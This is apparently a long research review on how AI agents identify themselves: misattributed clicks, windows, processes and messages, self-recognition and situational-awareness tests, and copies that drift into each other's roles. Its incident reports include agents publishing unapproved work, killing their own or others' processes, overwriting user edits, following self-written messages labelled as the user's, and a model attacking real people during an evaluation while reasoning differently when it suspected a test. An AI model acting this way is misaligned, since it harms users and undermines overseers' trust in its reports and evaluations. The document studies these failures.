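| What the agent acts through | Evidence that it is the agent's own | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor and active window | The pointer goes where the agent sends it | A person may be moving the same pointer, or another window may have come to the front |
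| Terminal session | Text that the agent types appears there | Two terminals can look identical |
| Running process | Its number, and the chain of processes that started it | Other programs can have the same name |
| User account | The system reports which account is active | A person and several agents may share one account |
| Files | The history of changes and their authors | The history records the name in the settings, whoever made the change |
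| Message history | A label showing who wrote each message | Software can attach the wrong label, and a summary can leave messages out |

An agent can sometimes use a test action to find out what is its own. If it is unsure which of two terminals is its own, it can print a random word and see which one shows it. Permissions are weaker evidence, because an agent running under a person's account can change almost everything that the person can.

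### Changes with an uncertain cause

On a shared computer, an agent has to work out which changes it caused. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, which introduces open software for computer-use agents, warn that an agent sharing the pointer and keyboard with a person must not attribute every change to itself. Suppose an agent's click on a Save button closes a window once in a hundred tries, and the person closes one about four times in a hundred during the same few seconds. The agent then causes only about one in five of the closures that follow its clicks, but it would attribute all of them to itself if it assumed it was alone.

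*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in tests that disrupted 369 desktop tasks in nine ways, such as simulating an accidental click or minimising the application. In the paper's case studies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, mistook the closing of a window for the result of its own previous action. When an accidental click opened a menu, the model also followed the menu instead of continuing to create a file.

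The model completed 24.2% of tasks without disruption, 22.5% with accidental clicks and 20.8% when its application was minimised. The first drop is about six tasks. Both drops also reflect the extra work of undoing the disruption, so they don't measure how often the model was wrong about what it had done. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

An agent can also attribute its own actions to something else. AI Village is a public experiment in which language models each have a Linux computer and work together through a shared chat. Its organisers report that Gemini 3 Pro, while playing chess, seemed to think its computer was operated by a human who was getting slow and needed coffee. They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced it was trapped, when it was only misclicking. These are anecdotes, and the second may only show that the model couldn't tell where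 its clicks were landing.

Some window errors are closer to failures of self-localization, because the agent can identify the pointer it controls but not where its actions will take effect. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a defect in the program UI-TARS-desktop that can send a click to the wrong window, because the screenshot shows the target but not which window will receive the click. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max selected an Amazon page but captured the Taobao page in front of it, and then had to switch. GPT-6 Astra captured the Amazon page directly.

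### The agent's own window and process

An agent that sees the whole desktop may see the window displaying its own output, and could treat that text as part of its task. No documented case found so far shows an agent doing this by accident. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that the harness for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, leaves Claude's terminal window out of every screenshot, so Claude never sees its own output there.

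In one user's anecdote, Claude found its own window when asked. *Claude Hacked Its Own Chat Session. Here's What Happened Next* describes how ithiria894 asked Claude Code to find the browser tab it was running in and type into the chat. Claude listed the tabs, took a screenshot of one and saw its own unfinished output with a progress indicator still spinning. It then deliberately sent itself a message, which arrived labelled as the user's. ithiria894 mentions no other Claude session among the tabs, so Claude may have had only one candidate.

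Agents have accidentally shut down the software they were running in. One user reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works in a terminal, needed to restart an application on Windows and ended every recent process named "node" or "dotnet", including at least one of its own. Its next two commands returned only a notice about an interruption, and the agent blamed an unreliable tool until the user asked whether it was still there. It had done the same thing on an earlier turn. A user of Google's coding program Antigravity reports that ending all "node" processes crashes the whole program.

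The agent may have known that its harness was a "node" process and written too broad a command. Either way, it could have checked by tracing the parent processes of its own terminal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that command-line agents don't see background processes by default, and recommends listing them before making changes. But a list helps only if the agent can tell which entry is its own. *zag-agent 0.16.0*, a small open-source tool, lets an agent refer to its own process as "self". The word works like Perry's "I" because it refers to a different process for each agent that uses it. Having "self" available doesn't protect an agent's own process when the agent ends processes by program name.

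The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who sells a coding agent, gives a second-hand account of a model that issued a command to end every process after its terminal hung. The command never ran. Schmalbach recommends giving each run its own system account and a restricted view of the running processes. Restarts would go through a supervisor program that could restart only the agent's own job. This protects other people's processes, but the agent could still end its own harness if the harness ran inside the same restricted area.

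### Messages attributed to the wrong author

A coding agent decides what it may do partly from its message history, so it matters whether the agent or the user wrote an instruction. Dwyer's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* describes an anecdote in which a user asked Claude for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote that they were intentional and that the article should be deployed. It published the draft, and when the user questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Claude then corrected the typos and published the article again.

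*Edward James Young's Shortform* reports that Claude Code made a similar error while monitoring training runs by itself. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message labelled as coming from a human, then followed it. Some of these messages changed how it monitored the runs.

When a model attributes its own words to the user, it isn't clear whether the model or the harness causes the error. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, at first suspected that the harness was labelling Claude's reasoning as the user's. If so, the model was correctly reading a mislabelled history. But other people reported the same problem with different models and interfaces, often when a conversation was close to the model's maximum length. Those reports would fit a model losing track of who wrote what.

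In other cases the software is clearly at fault. According to the forum post *"here is the screenshot" messages*, a browser tool for the code editor Cursor added a message with a screenshot to the chat as if the user had sent it. If a second Cursor window was open, the message could arrive in that window's conversation and trigger unwanted requests. The agent there would have no obvious way to tell that the message came from another session.

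### A comment on somebody else's blog

The most detailed case comes from AI Village, where the agents spent part of November 2025 writing blogs. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that every session starts with a prompt containing the agent's identity, its goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. After 40 actions, the agent chooses what to add to that file and condenses it when it gets too long.

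Zack M. Davis, a reader of the blogs, recounts the incident in *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025). Davis had left a comment for Claude Opus 4.5 about whether AI agents are too gullible. Opus replied, and at 10:29 on 27 November it mentioned the comment in the shared chat. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that, "as I mentioned earlier", Davis had asked a question on its blog. Sonnet had mistaken Opus's message for its own. It searched its four posts, didn't find the comment, and said that the comment didn't seem to exist.

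Opus then began to doubt that it had replied to the comment. It correctly noted that the comment would be on its own blog, not Sonnet's, but when it checked, a confusing page showed an empty reply box. Opus concluded that it had never replied, so it replied again. It then found both replies, but still published an essay repeating the claim that it had imagined the first one, which the essay attributed to "an earlier version of me". A reader had to explain that Opus hadn't imagined anything. Meanwhile, a third model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote its own post in response to the comment, as if Davis had addressed the comment to that model.

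Sonnet made its mistake because it failed to work out which agent in the chat was itself, although its prompt identified it. Davis suggests that the various Claude models can't consistently tell one another apart by name and version number. Opus knew which agent it was, but had no memory of writing the reply and misread the page. Davis blames Opus's mistake mainly on gullibility, because it accepted Sonnet's confident report. The name on the published reply would have been better evidence than either agent's memory.

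The incident caused little harm beyond wasted time, a duplicate reply and a misleading essay. It is also only one episode, though unusually well documented, and the models involved are now a year old.

### Work and accounts that drop out of memory

Coding agents usually replace a long history with a summary, a step called compaction. A user complains in *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often loses track of its completed work after compaction and may repeat it. If the user tells it to review the files and history, it can work out what it has done and continue correctly. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, another user describes repeated compactions during a small change, after which Codex sometimes raised problems it had already fixed.

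The agents in these anecdotes from 2026 forgot their work, which is not quite the same as disowning it. An agent that repeats a task may never consider who did it the first time. To disown the work, it would have to see the finished change and attribute it to somebody else.

An agent can lose track of an account in the same way. The AI Village organisers report that an agent sometimes stops remembering that it has a Twitter account and never posts again. The account still exists and the agent could use it, but its memory file doesn't record that the account is its own.

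The 2025 forum post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* reports that when a person edited files while Codex was working, Codex restored the files to their earlier state as "clean up". Codex may have mistaken the edits for its own leftovers, or it may have known they weren't its own and removed them for that reason. The post doesn't include Codex's reasoning, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

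### No known error rate

No computer-use benchmark found so far scores self-identification separately. *AgentHijack* comes closest, but it scores only whether the agent completed the task. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the failures of screen-operating agents into misunderstanding the task, misreading the screen, overlooking hidden operations and clicking in the wrong place. An agent that mistook a person's action for its own would probably count as misreading the screen.

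Ordinary benchmarks also give agents little opportunity to make the mistake. Zhou and colleagues point out that these benchmarks typically reserve the machine for the agent, so nobody else is moving the pointer or editing files. The frequency of these errors is therefore unknown, and anecdotes can't establish it because people report striking failures and rarely count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

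A benchmark could measure whether an agent can tell its own changes from another user's by having a script act as the second user. After each change, the agent would have to state whether it or the other user had made it, and the harness would check the answer against its record of both sets of inputs. If each made half the changes, an agent that always named itself would score 50%.

### Names, accounts and records

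Developers can reduce these errors by making the agent specify what it is acting on. The desktop agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) leaves part of this to its harness, which manages the active window so that each action reaches the intended control. In Zhou and colleagues' software, every operation is tied to a particular device, window or tab, and selecting a new one doesn't redirect earlier operations. This prevents a click from going to whichever window is in front. But the window's contents can still change before the click arrives, and an agent that chose the wrong tab will keep acting on it.

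A lock can keep two sessions from using the screen at once. In Claude Code, the first session to control the screen holds the lock until it exits, and Anthropic states that a second session gets an error naming the holder. The lock doesn't stop a person from moving the mouse or two sessions from editing the same files. Giving each session its own branch, a separate line of changes to the code, would keep their edits apart until someone merges them.

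Separate accounts help distinguish an agent from its user. Anthropic's *How multiplayer agents differ* explains that an agent working for one person normally has that person's credentials, whereas an agent shared by a team has its own identity. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes sessions in which the agent runs under its own account and Windows attributes all its actions there to that account. A separate desktop doesn't by itself give the agent a separate account. *UFO2* (2025) gives the agent a virtual desktop so that it doesn't take over the user's mouse, but programs on that desktop still run with the user's identity and credentials.

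Even agents with separate accounts can mix them up. In one anecdote, two agents on the same Linux machine stored their Twitter credentials in the same folder. One ran its setup routine and overwrote the other's credentials. The second agent's posts about its struggles as an AI entrepreneur then appeared on the account of a log-monitoring service. Its posting command had not changed, so it could have noticed the mistake only by checking which account the posts appeared under.

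Records of who did what can help an agent after its memory has failed. GitHub keeps session logs of its coding agent's reasoning and the tools it used. In AI Village, an agent can ask about a past period, and another AI with the full chat transcript answers. Sun and colleagues added a second agent, the "onlooker", which used the same model as the first and described every change on the screen, including those the first agent didn't cause. With the onlooker and further training, their agent completed 24.4% of tasks with accidental clicks, up from 22.5%. But its success rate also rose from 24.2% to 27.8% when there were no disruptions, so better attribution may explain little of the gain.

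A record helps an agent only if it is accurate and the agent consults it. Many records show only the route by which something arrived. When Claude typed into its own chat window, the software labelled the message as the user's because it came through the user's input box. Records would be more reliable if the harness logged each action as the agent took it, with the session's identifier, so that the agent could later match a message or a change to the action that produced it.

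## What tests of situational awareness measure and miss

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with its use of that knowledge. Many tests of it consist largely of questions such as "Which model are you?" Such a question would not have revealed the problem in AI Village, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook another agent's message for its own even though its prompt included its name.

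### Knowing about a model and knowing that one is that model

*Self-Awareness*, a proposal for tests of situational awareness written at OpenAI in 2022, separates three abilities. Self-knowledge means knowing facts about a named model, such as how its developer trained it. Introspection means knowing some of those facts directly instead of inferring them from training data. Self-location, the proposal's term for self-identification, means knowing that the named model is oneself.

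The proposal describes a hypothetical model called OracleBot that has read everything about OracleBot and can predict what researchers' instruments would find inside it, but does not know that it is OracleBot. Suppose it reads that OracleBot should answer a certain prompt with "blue". It could recite this rule on request and still answer the prompt with "red", whereas a model that had identified itself as OracleBot would answer "blue".

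Factual questions can't test whether a model can identify itself in an environment, because it can learn to say "I am a language model made by X" without having that ability. Much of what models say about themselves may also not be specific to them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with predictions made from the outside, and concludes that the descriptions are generic.

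### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the dataset's tasks include reporting facts about oneself, recognising one's own text, working out whether one is in deployment, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Later tests still borrow from it, and *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses several of its tasks. The table paraphrases some of the items.

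| Task | What the model has to answer | Does it require self-identification? |
|---|---|---|
| Human defaults | Whether it needs three meals a day to live | No, only the fact that it is an AI |
| Influence | Whether this conversation can change how it responds in future | No, only facts about how such models work |
| Stages | Whether its answer to a given text would feed into an evaluation of it | No, the question is about its circumstances |
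| "Who" | Which of two writers, Entity 1 or Entity 2, is itself | Yes, between two candidates |
| "Groups" | Which of the two writers produced each of two new texts | No, matching the styles is enough |

For the first two tasks, AwarenessBench adds an instruction that "you" refers to the model itself. The model therefore doesn't have to work out which entity it is, as Perry's shopper had to, and only has to answer a question about what AI systems can do.

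The "who" task comes closest to self-identification. The model continues a short passage that a person wrote. It then sees its own continuation beside the person's and has to say which writer it is. But a model that knows it is an AI can answer by picking the text that looks machine-written, without having to distinguish its own writing from another model's.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest being GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 with 63.6. These totals are a weak measure of self-identification, because only three of the benchmark's 15 parts come from the 2024 dataset and the others cover topics such as cultural norms and planning. On the questions about meals and influence, the models averaged about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. No scores found so far cover the strongest models of late 2026.

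Researchers also dispute what the original dataset measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on a general knowledge test. A high score may reflect greater general knowledge, including knowledge of language models.

### Two ways to test recognition of one's own text

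In a paired test, the model sees two texts and must identify the one it wrote. Models often favour whichever text comes first, so *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) shows every pair in both orders. In a single-text test, the model sees one text and answers yes or no when asked whether it wrote it.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a single-text test on ten models. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged whether each text from all ten models was its own. A model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time, but the ten models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of the texts.

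Accuracy is a poor measure here, because it depends mostly on how readily a model says yes. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates that readiness from the ability to tell the texts apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*H* is the share of its own texts that the model claims, and *F* is the share of other models' texts that it claims. The function *z* converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. If a model claims 40% of its own texts and 15% of the others, *d′* is about 0.8, so it has some ability to recognise its own texts. Yet its accuracy is only 80.5%, below the 90% it would get by always answering no. An accuracy below 90% therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own text.

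A second task gives stronger evidence because models can't answer no every time. Bai and colleagues asked each model to pick the writer of a text from a list of all ten models. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as they would be by guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their answers on short texts and 98% on long ones, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

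Even this task tests knowledge of model names as well as self-recognition. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a false entry because, as far as it knew, OpenAI had not released such a model. It therefore could not have chosen itself, no matter how well it recognised its own style.

A model's answers can fall far short of the information it has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages meant to sound human. Asked later whether a human or an AI had written each message, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Opus at most 14%. But Opus's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Opus could partly tell them apart, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high. Because the test covered only human versus AI authorship,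 even a perfect score would not have shown that Opus recognised itself.

### Better, more familiar or one's own

According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more when acting as judges. This matters because developers often use models to grade other models. The obvious explanation is that a judge recognises its own work and rewards it.

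A judge with no ability to recognise itself could produce the same pattern. Suppose it always picks the better text, whether it is asked which text it wrote or which it prefers. If its own text is better in 80% of pairs, it will pick its own text 80% of the time on both questions. A weaker writer whose text is better in 55% of pairs will score 55% on both. Across many models, measured recognition and favouritism will then rise together, even though no model recognises its own text.

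In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions that would help them recognize their own answers, then pick those answers out from others. They found no general or consistent self-recognition. Instead, the models seemed to pick the answer they considered best, and they tended to agree about which models produced the best answers.

Familiarity is harder to rule out. A model writes what it considers likely, so it usually finds its own text more predictable than someone else's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict what comes next with more certainty after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both models are playing a pirate. A model could use this difference as evidence of authorship, but it could also just tend to pick the more predictable text, whatever the question.

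An experimenter could separate these cases by asking the model to pick the text that it did *not* write. A model that attributes the texts will switch its answer, but one that always picks the better or more familiar text will give the same answer as before, so its accuracy will fall from 80% to 20%.

Several studies have instead tried to remove quality and familiarity from the comparison.

- *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) looked at cases where a judge's favouritism was harmful, and found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference. The judge may still have believed that its answer was better, which could explain both.
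- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the texts that each judge found least surprising. On a ratio where 1 means no favouritism, judges still scored 1.48 for computer code but only 1.03 for health answers. Familiarity may therefore explain most of the effect in one field and much less in the other.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* kept the work the same and changed only the stated author. Judges' own work averaged 5.16 points under a true label and 4.60 when the label attributed it to another model.

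The label experiment gives the clearest evidence that believing "this is mine" can raise a score, because neither quality nor familiarity changed. It provides no evidence that models can form that belief without a label. Labels don't always have this effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing who wrote each answer reduced favouritism by about 8%.

### A game about what the player knows

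*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game to test whether models apply to themselves what they understand about others. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. The players see objects go into containers, but a player who leaves the room doesn't learn what happens to the objects in the meantime. At the end of each scene, the game names a player who must say what is in one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what is in a container or ask someone, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing any.

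Ackerman ran 26 types of scenario ten times each on 28 models. For example, if B left before C swapped an apple for a ball, the model should tell B about the ball. If the model left while others stayed, it should recognise that its information may be out of date and ask B. Ackerman also tested ten people, who did well on every part.

Models that had to act without reasoning did not. The table gives average results for seven of the more capable ones. In the second version, the prompt stated outright what each player knew or believed. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

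| What the model has to work out | Ordinary scene | Knowledge stated |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true | 64% | 97% |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

Five of the seven scored exactly 50% on the first task, the score they would have got by always choosing to pass. Newer models were no better at it, although they had improved at judging what others knew. With reasoning, some models matched people on all the tasks. They tended to succeed when they referred to the player as "I" in their reasoning and to fail when they used "you", although models that used "I" very heavily often kept stating that they knew the answer.

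The scoring may make models look worse on the first task than they are. Asking loses half a point and secures one, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing earns one point if the object is still there, so its expected value is the probability *p* that nobody has moved it. Asking is better only if *p* is below one half, and a model can't tell from the rules how often players move things, so a model that passes may be taking a reasonable gamble. The task of helping a misinformed teammate doesn't have this ambiguity, because the model has information showing that the teammate is wrong.

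Ackerman also removed the gamble by asking models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held. Six models averaged 61.5% when asked about themselves and 95% when asked about their teammate, so the deficit seems real. The improvement in the second column is less informative, because that version also reminded the model that things can happen while it is out of the room.

The prompt assigns the model the role of player A, so this doesn't test self-identification. The models correctly identify themselves as player A but fail at a later step, because they don't account for the fact that player A can miss things.

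### Recognising a test

A model may also work out that it is in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of models before their release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

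A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being able to recognise a test. If it did so in every conversation, its rate would be 100% in both tests and ordinary use, and it could not tell the two apart. Researchers therefore need both rates, just as they need both *H* and *F* for own-text recognition. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the institute, examines both how often models raise the possibility and how well they can distinguish tests from real use.

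A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also have no effect on what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

An agent can know that it is in a test without knowing which entity it is. In the game with the red squares, "this is a test" is true whichever square the agent controls, so being certain of it doesn't help the agent identify its square. An agent can also find its square at once without ever suspecting a test.

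A model can also correctly recognize that it is in a test but be wrong about who else is part of it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In replications of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions.

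### How a mistaken identity distorts scores

A model that misidentifies itself can score lower than its knowledge warrants. When Bai and colleagues asked GLM ten times who it was, half of its answers were "Claude." With that mistake, GLM would also name the wrong developer when asked who made it, even if it could correctly answer who made GLM.

A model's mistake about itself can go unnoticed, or even raise its score. A GLM that believes it is Claude will still correctly say that it doesn't eat meals, because that is true of both. GPT-4.1 named itself as the writer of every text in the ten-model task, so it would have scored 100% on a test that used only its own texts. Guesses can also look like knowledge, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose its own colour in 11 of 21 rooms without a mirror.

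Tests with several agents could overstate or understate an agent's awareness if agents confuse who wrote what. Suppose one agent writes "this looks like an evaluation" in a shared log. A second agent may mistake the line for its own earlier thought and repeat it, and an examiner would then count that agent as aware of the test. If the first agent later attributes the line to someone else and drops the idea, the examiner may count it as unaware.

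### A sound test

A sound test needs several candidates, no labels, a control without evidence, and a score based on action. The room with four identical red squares can provide all of these. Suppose the walls are placed so that the first step towards the exit is up for one square, down for another, left for a third and right for the last. The model gets ten moves to experiment. Then the harness freezes the screen, and the model's next keypress is its answer. A model that plans its route from the wrong square will press the wrong key, and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

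The experimenter runs the test in three versions. In the main one, the model has to find its square. In the control, the harness disconnects the keys during the ten moves, so that the screen contains no evidence, and picks one square at random as the correct one. In the last version, the prompt states which square is the model's, which measures how well it can plan and read the screen. If the model identifies itself in a share *k* of the trials and otherwise does as well as in the control, its success rate *s* in the main version will be

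s = k × c + (1 − k) × g, so k = (s − g) / (c − g)

where *c* is its success rate with the label and *g* is its rate in the control. With rates of 64% in the main version, 90% with the label and 25% in the control, *k* is 0.6. The estimate will be too low for a model that confidently follows the wrong square, because such a model is right less often than one that guesses. Forty trials are enough for a first answer, since a guesser would get 20 or more right less than once in a thousand tests.

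*Self-Awareness* proposes a version for language models that needs no game. Developers would add documents to the training data stating that model A should complete a certain prompt with one word and model B with another, without showing either model the prompt followed by its own word. After training, they would give model A the prompt. If it responded with A's word, it would have treated a fact about A as a fact about itself. The documents could describe each model indirectly, so that the model could not pass just by memorising its name. Only someone who controls the training can run this test.

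A test of own-text recognition could give a model four unsigned drafts of similar quality, each from a different model, and tell it to revise only its own. In some trials, none of the drafts would be its own, and the right action would be to change nothing. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can tell its writing from that of other models, not from that of a copy running elsewhere, which would write in the same way.

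## Agents that run alongside copies of themselves

Copies of one language model running at the same time are harder to tell apart than any of the candidates discussed so far. They have the same name and writing style, and often respond to the same input in the same way. An agent may not be able to identify itself by acting and watching what happens, because behaviour that is always identical can't distinguish one copy from another.

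Developers often run copies of an agent side by side. *The Artificial Self* (2026), an essay on identity in AI systems, gives the example of Claude Code, which routinely starts subagents to do parts of a job. To identify its own part, each copy needs something the others lack, such as a label from the harness ("you are worker 2"), a private history of what it has done, or a choice it made at random.

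### Labels, histories and random choices

Giving copies different labels helps them act differently only if the labels are tied to different actions. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tests agents built on the same model that have to choose targets. In the competitive setting, they make progress only if they choose different targets. Even with public roles, Leader and Follower, the agents completed no episodes at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. The roles didn't specify which target each agent should take. A rule such as "the Leader takes the target on the left" would probably have led them to choose different targets immediately.

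The agents did better in that setting when they predicted each other's choices and picked something else. Prediction didn't solve the cooperative setting, where all the agents have to pick the same target, because an agent that predicts a copy of itself only repeats the reasoning it already had.

Private histories can't help copies tell themselves apart until those histories differ. *LoopBench* (2025) places 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring, where each repeatedly picks one of two colours and tries not to match its neighbours. Suppose three copies all start with red. Each sees two red neighbours and switches to blue, then sees two blue neighbours and switches back. Their histories are private but identical, so if they all follow the same fixed rule based only on their own history, they will keep switching together forever.

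Copies can break the tie by choosing at random. If two copies each pick one of two tasks at random and try again whenever they clash, there is about a 3% chance that they will still be clashing after five rounds. A larger group can draw numbers, post them and take tasks in numerical order. If four copies each draw a number from 1 to 1,000, the chance that any two match is about 0.6%. The harness should supply the numbers, because a model asked to name a random number may produce some numbers more often than others, and its copies would share that bias.

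Copies sometimes benefit from thinking alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models played short games against copies of themselves without communicating. Identical reasoning helped when both players gained from making the same choice, and hurt when they had to choose differently. Adding a third action could also remove the benefit. DeepSeek-R1 14B did well in nearly every type of game with two possible actions, but in only one type with three.

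*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on nine coordination problems without giving them any shared conventions, and found that neither more capable models nor more reasoning effort reliably improved the results.

### How a conversation marks its authors

A chat model usually reads a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled "user" or "assistant". In training, it learns to write the messages labelled "assistant". When two copies talk to each other, neither is a human user, so the harness has to prepare a separate version of the conversation for each copy.

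Suppose one copy plays a hotel guest and the other plays the hotel's booking agent. When the guest asks for a room, the harness labels the message "assistant" in the guest's transcript and "user" in the booking agent's. When the booking agent replies with an offer, the harness reverses the labels. Each copy therefore always sees its own messages labeled "assistant" and its partner's labeled "user", and a system prompt at the top of each transcript assigns the copy its role.

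An agent that uses role labels to tell its own messages from a copy's can confuse the two if the labels are wrong. For example, if the harness keeps only one transcript and shows it to both copies, one of them will see its own messages labeled "user". The agent can also confuse them when the labels are right, because both copies were trained to be the assistant and the messages under "user" also sound like an assistant's.

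Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measured how much the labels matter. Their software stores each message with the name of its author, then relabels the whole history for whichever agent is about to read it. For agent *i* and a message by author *s*,

label = SELF if s = i, otherwise PARTNER

The words and their order stay the same. Luo and Laban compared this with a standard transcript in conversations between a "client" with an invented personality and a "responder" who gave advice. Two people checked whether either agent ever wrote something that suited its partner's role better than its own. The table gives the share of conversations where this happened with the standard transcript.

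| Client | GPT-4o-mini as responder | DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the new labels, the human raters found no such conversations in any of the nine pairings. A language model that also judged the conversations still flagged between 3% and 24% of them, so the true rate may not be zero. By either measure, the problem became less common in every pairing except one, where the model judge's rate rose from 4% to 7%.

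Talking to a copy may make the confusion worse. The rate of confusion averaged 47% in pairs of the same model and 33% in mixed pairs. But the choice of client made a bigger difference, and three models are too few to establish a general effect.

### Role drift

Role drift, in which an agent takes on its partner's role, occurred as early as 2023 in CAMEL, a system where one model gives instructions and another carries them out. The second model sometimes began giving the instructions, a problem known as role flipping.

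*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied role drift on a much larger scale. The paper calls it echoing and defines it as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and mirroring its partner. The study included more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring system, and kept its own version of the conversation.

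In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash was booking a hotel room for a customer. The hotel's agent offered a late checkout, which brought the price to $160 a night. Gemini replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. In another conversation, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells. The seller had no details about them, so o3 wrote a formal proposal to sell the seller 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

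GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had taken on the other's role (role drift). It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 sampled conversations. Other judges found role drift more often. On a shared sample, GPT-4o found it in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%, so the exact rates depend on the judge.

| Customer's model | Role drift in negotiations |
|---|---|
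| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% overall |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% overall |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In most of the conversations, the two agents also ran on different models, so the results don't isolate the effect of talking to a copy.

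Role drift was rarer in medical consultations, where most models never drifted, although Llama 3.1 8B did in 30% of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient may help agents keep to their roles.

### Why agents drift

Agents usually drifted late in the conversation, at turn 7.6 on average. One proposed reason is attention decay, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as the system prompt losing influence as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which LLaMA-2-70B talked to a copy of itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds.

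But the agents also close the deal in late turns, when phrases such as "your booking is confirmed" are normal, so the stage of the negotiation could explain the drift instead of attention decay. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the agents discuss something else for ten turns before they negotiate. If attention decay is the cause, they should then drift earlier in the negotiation.

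Models that reasoned before answering drifted only slightly less often than those that didn't (32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7%), and the rate was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer didn't stop the drift entirely either.

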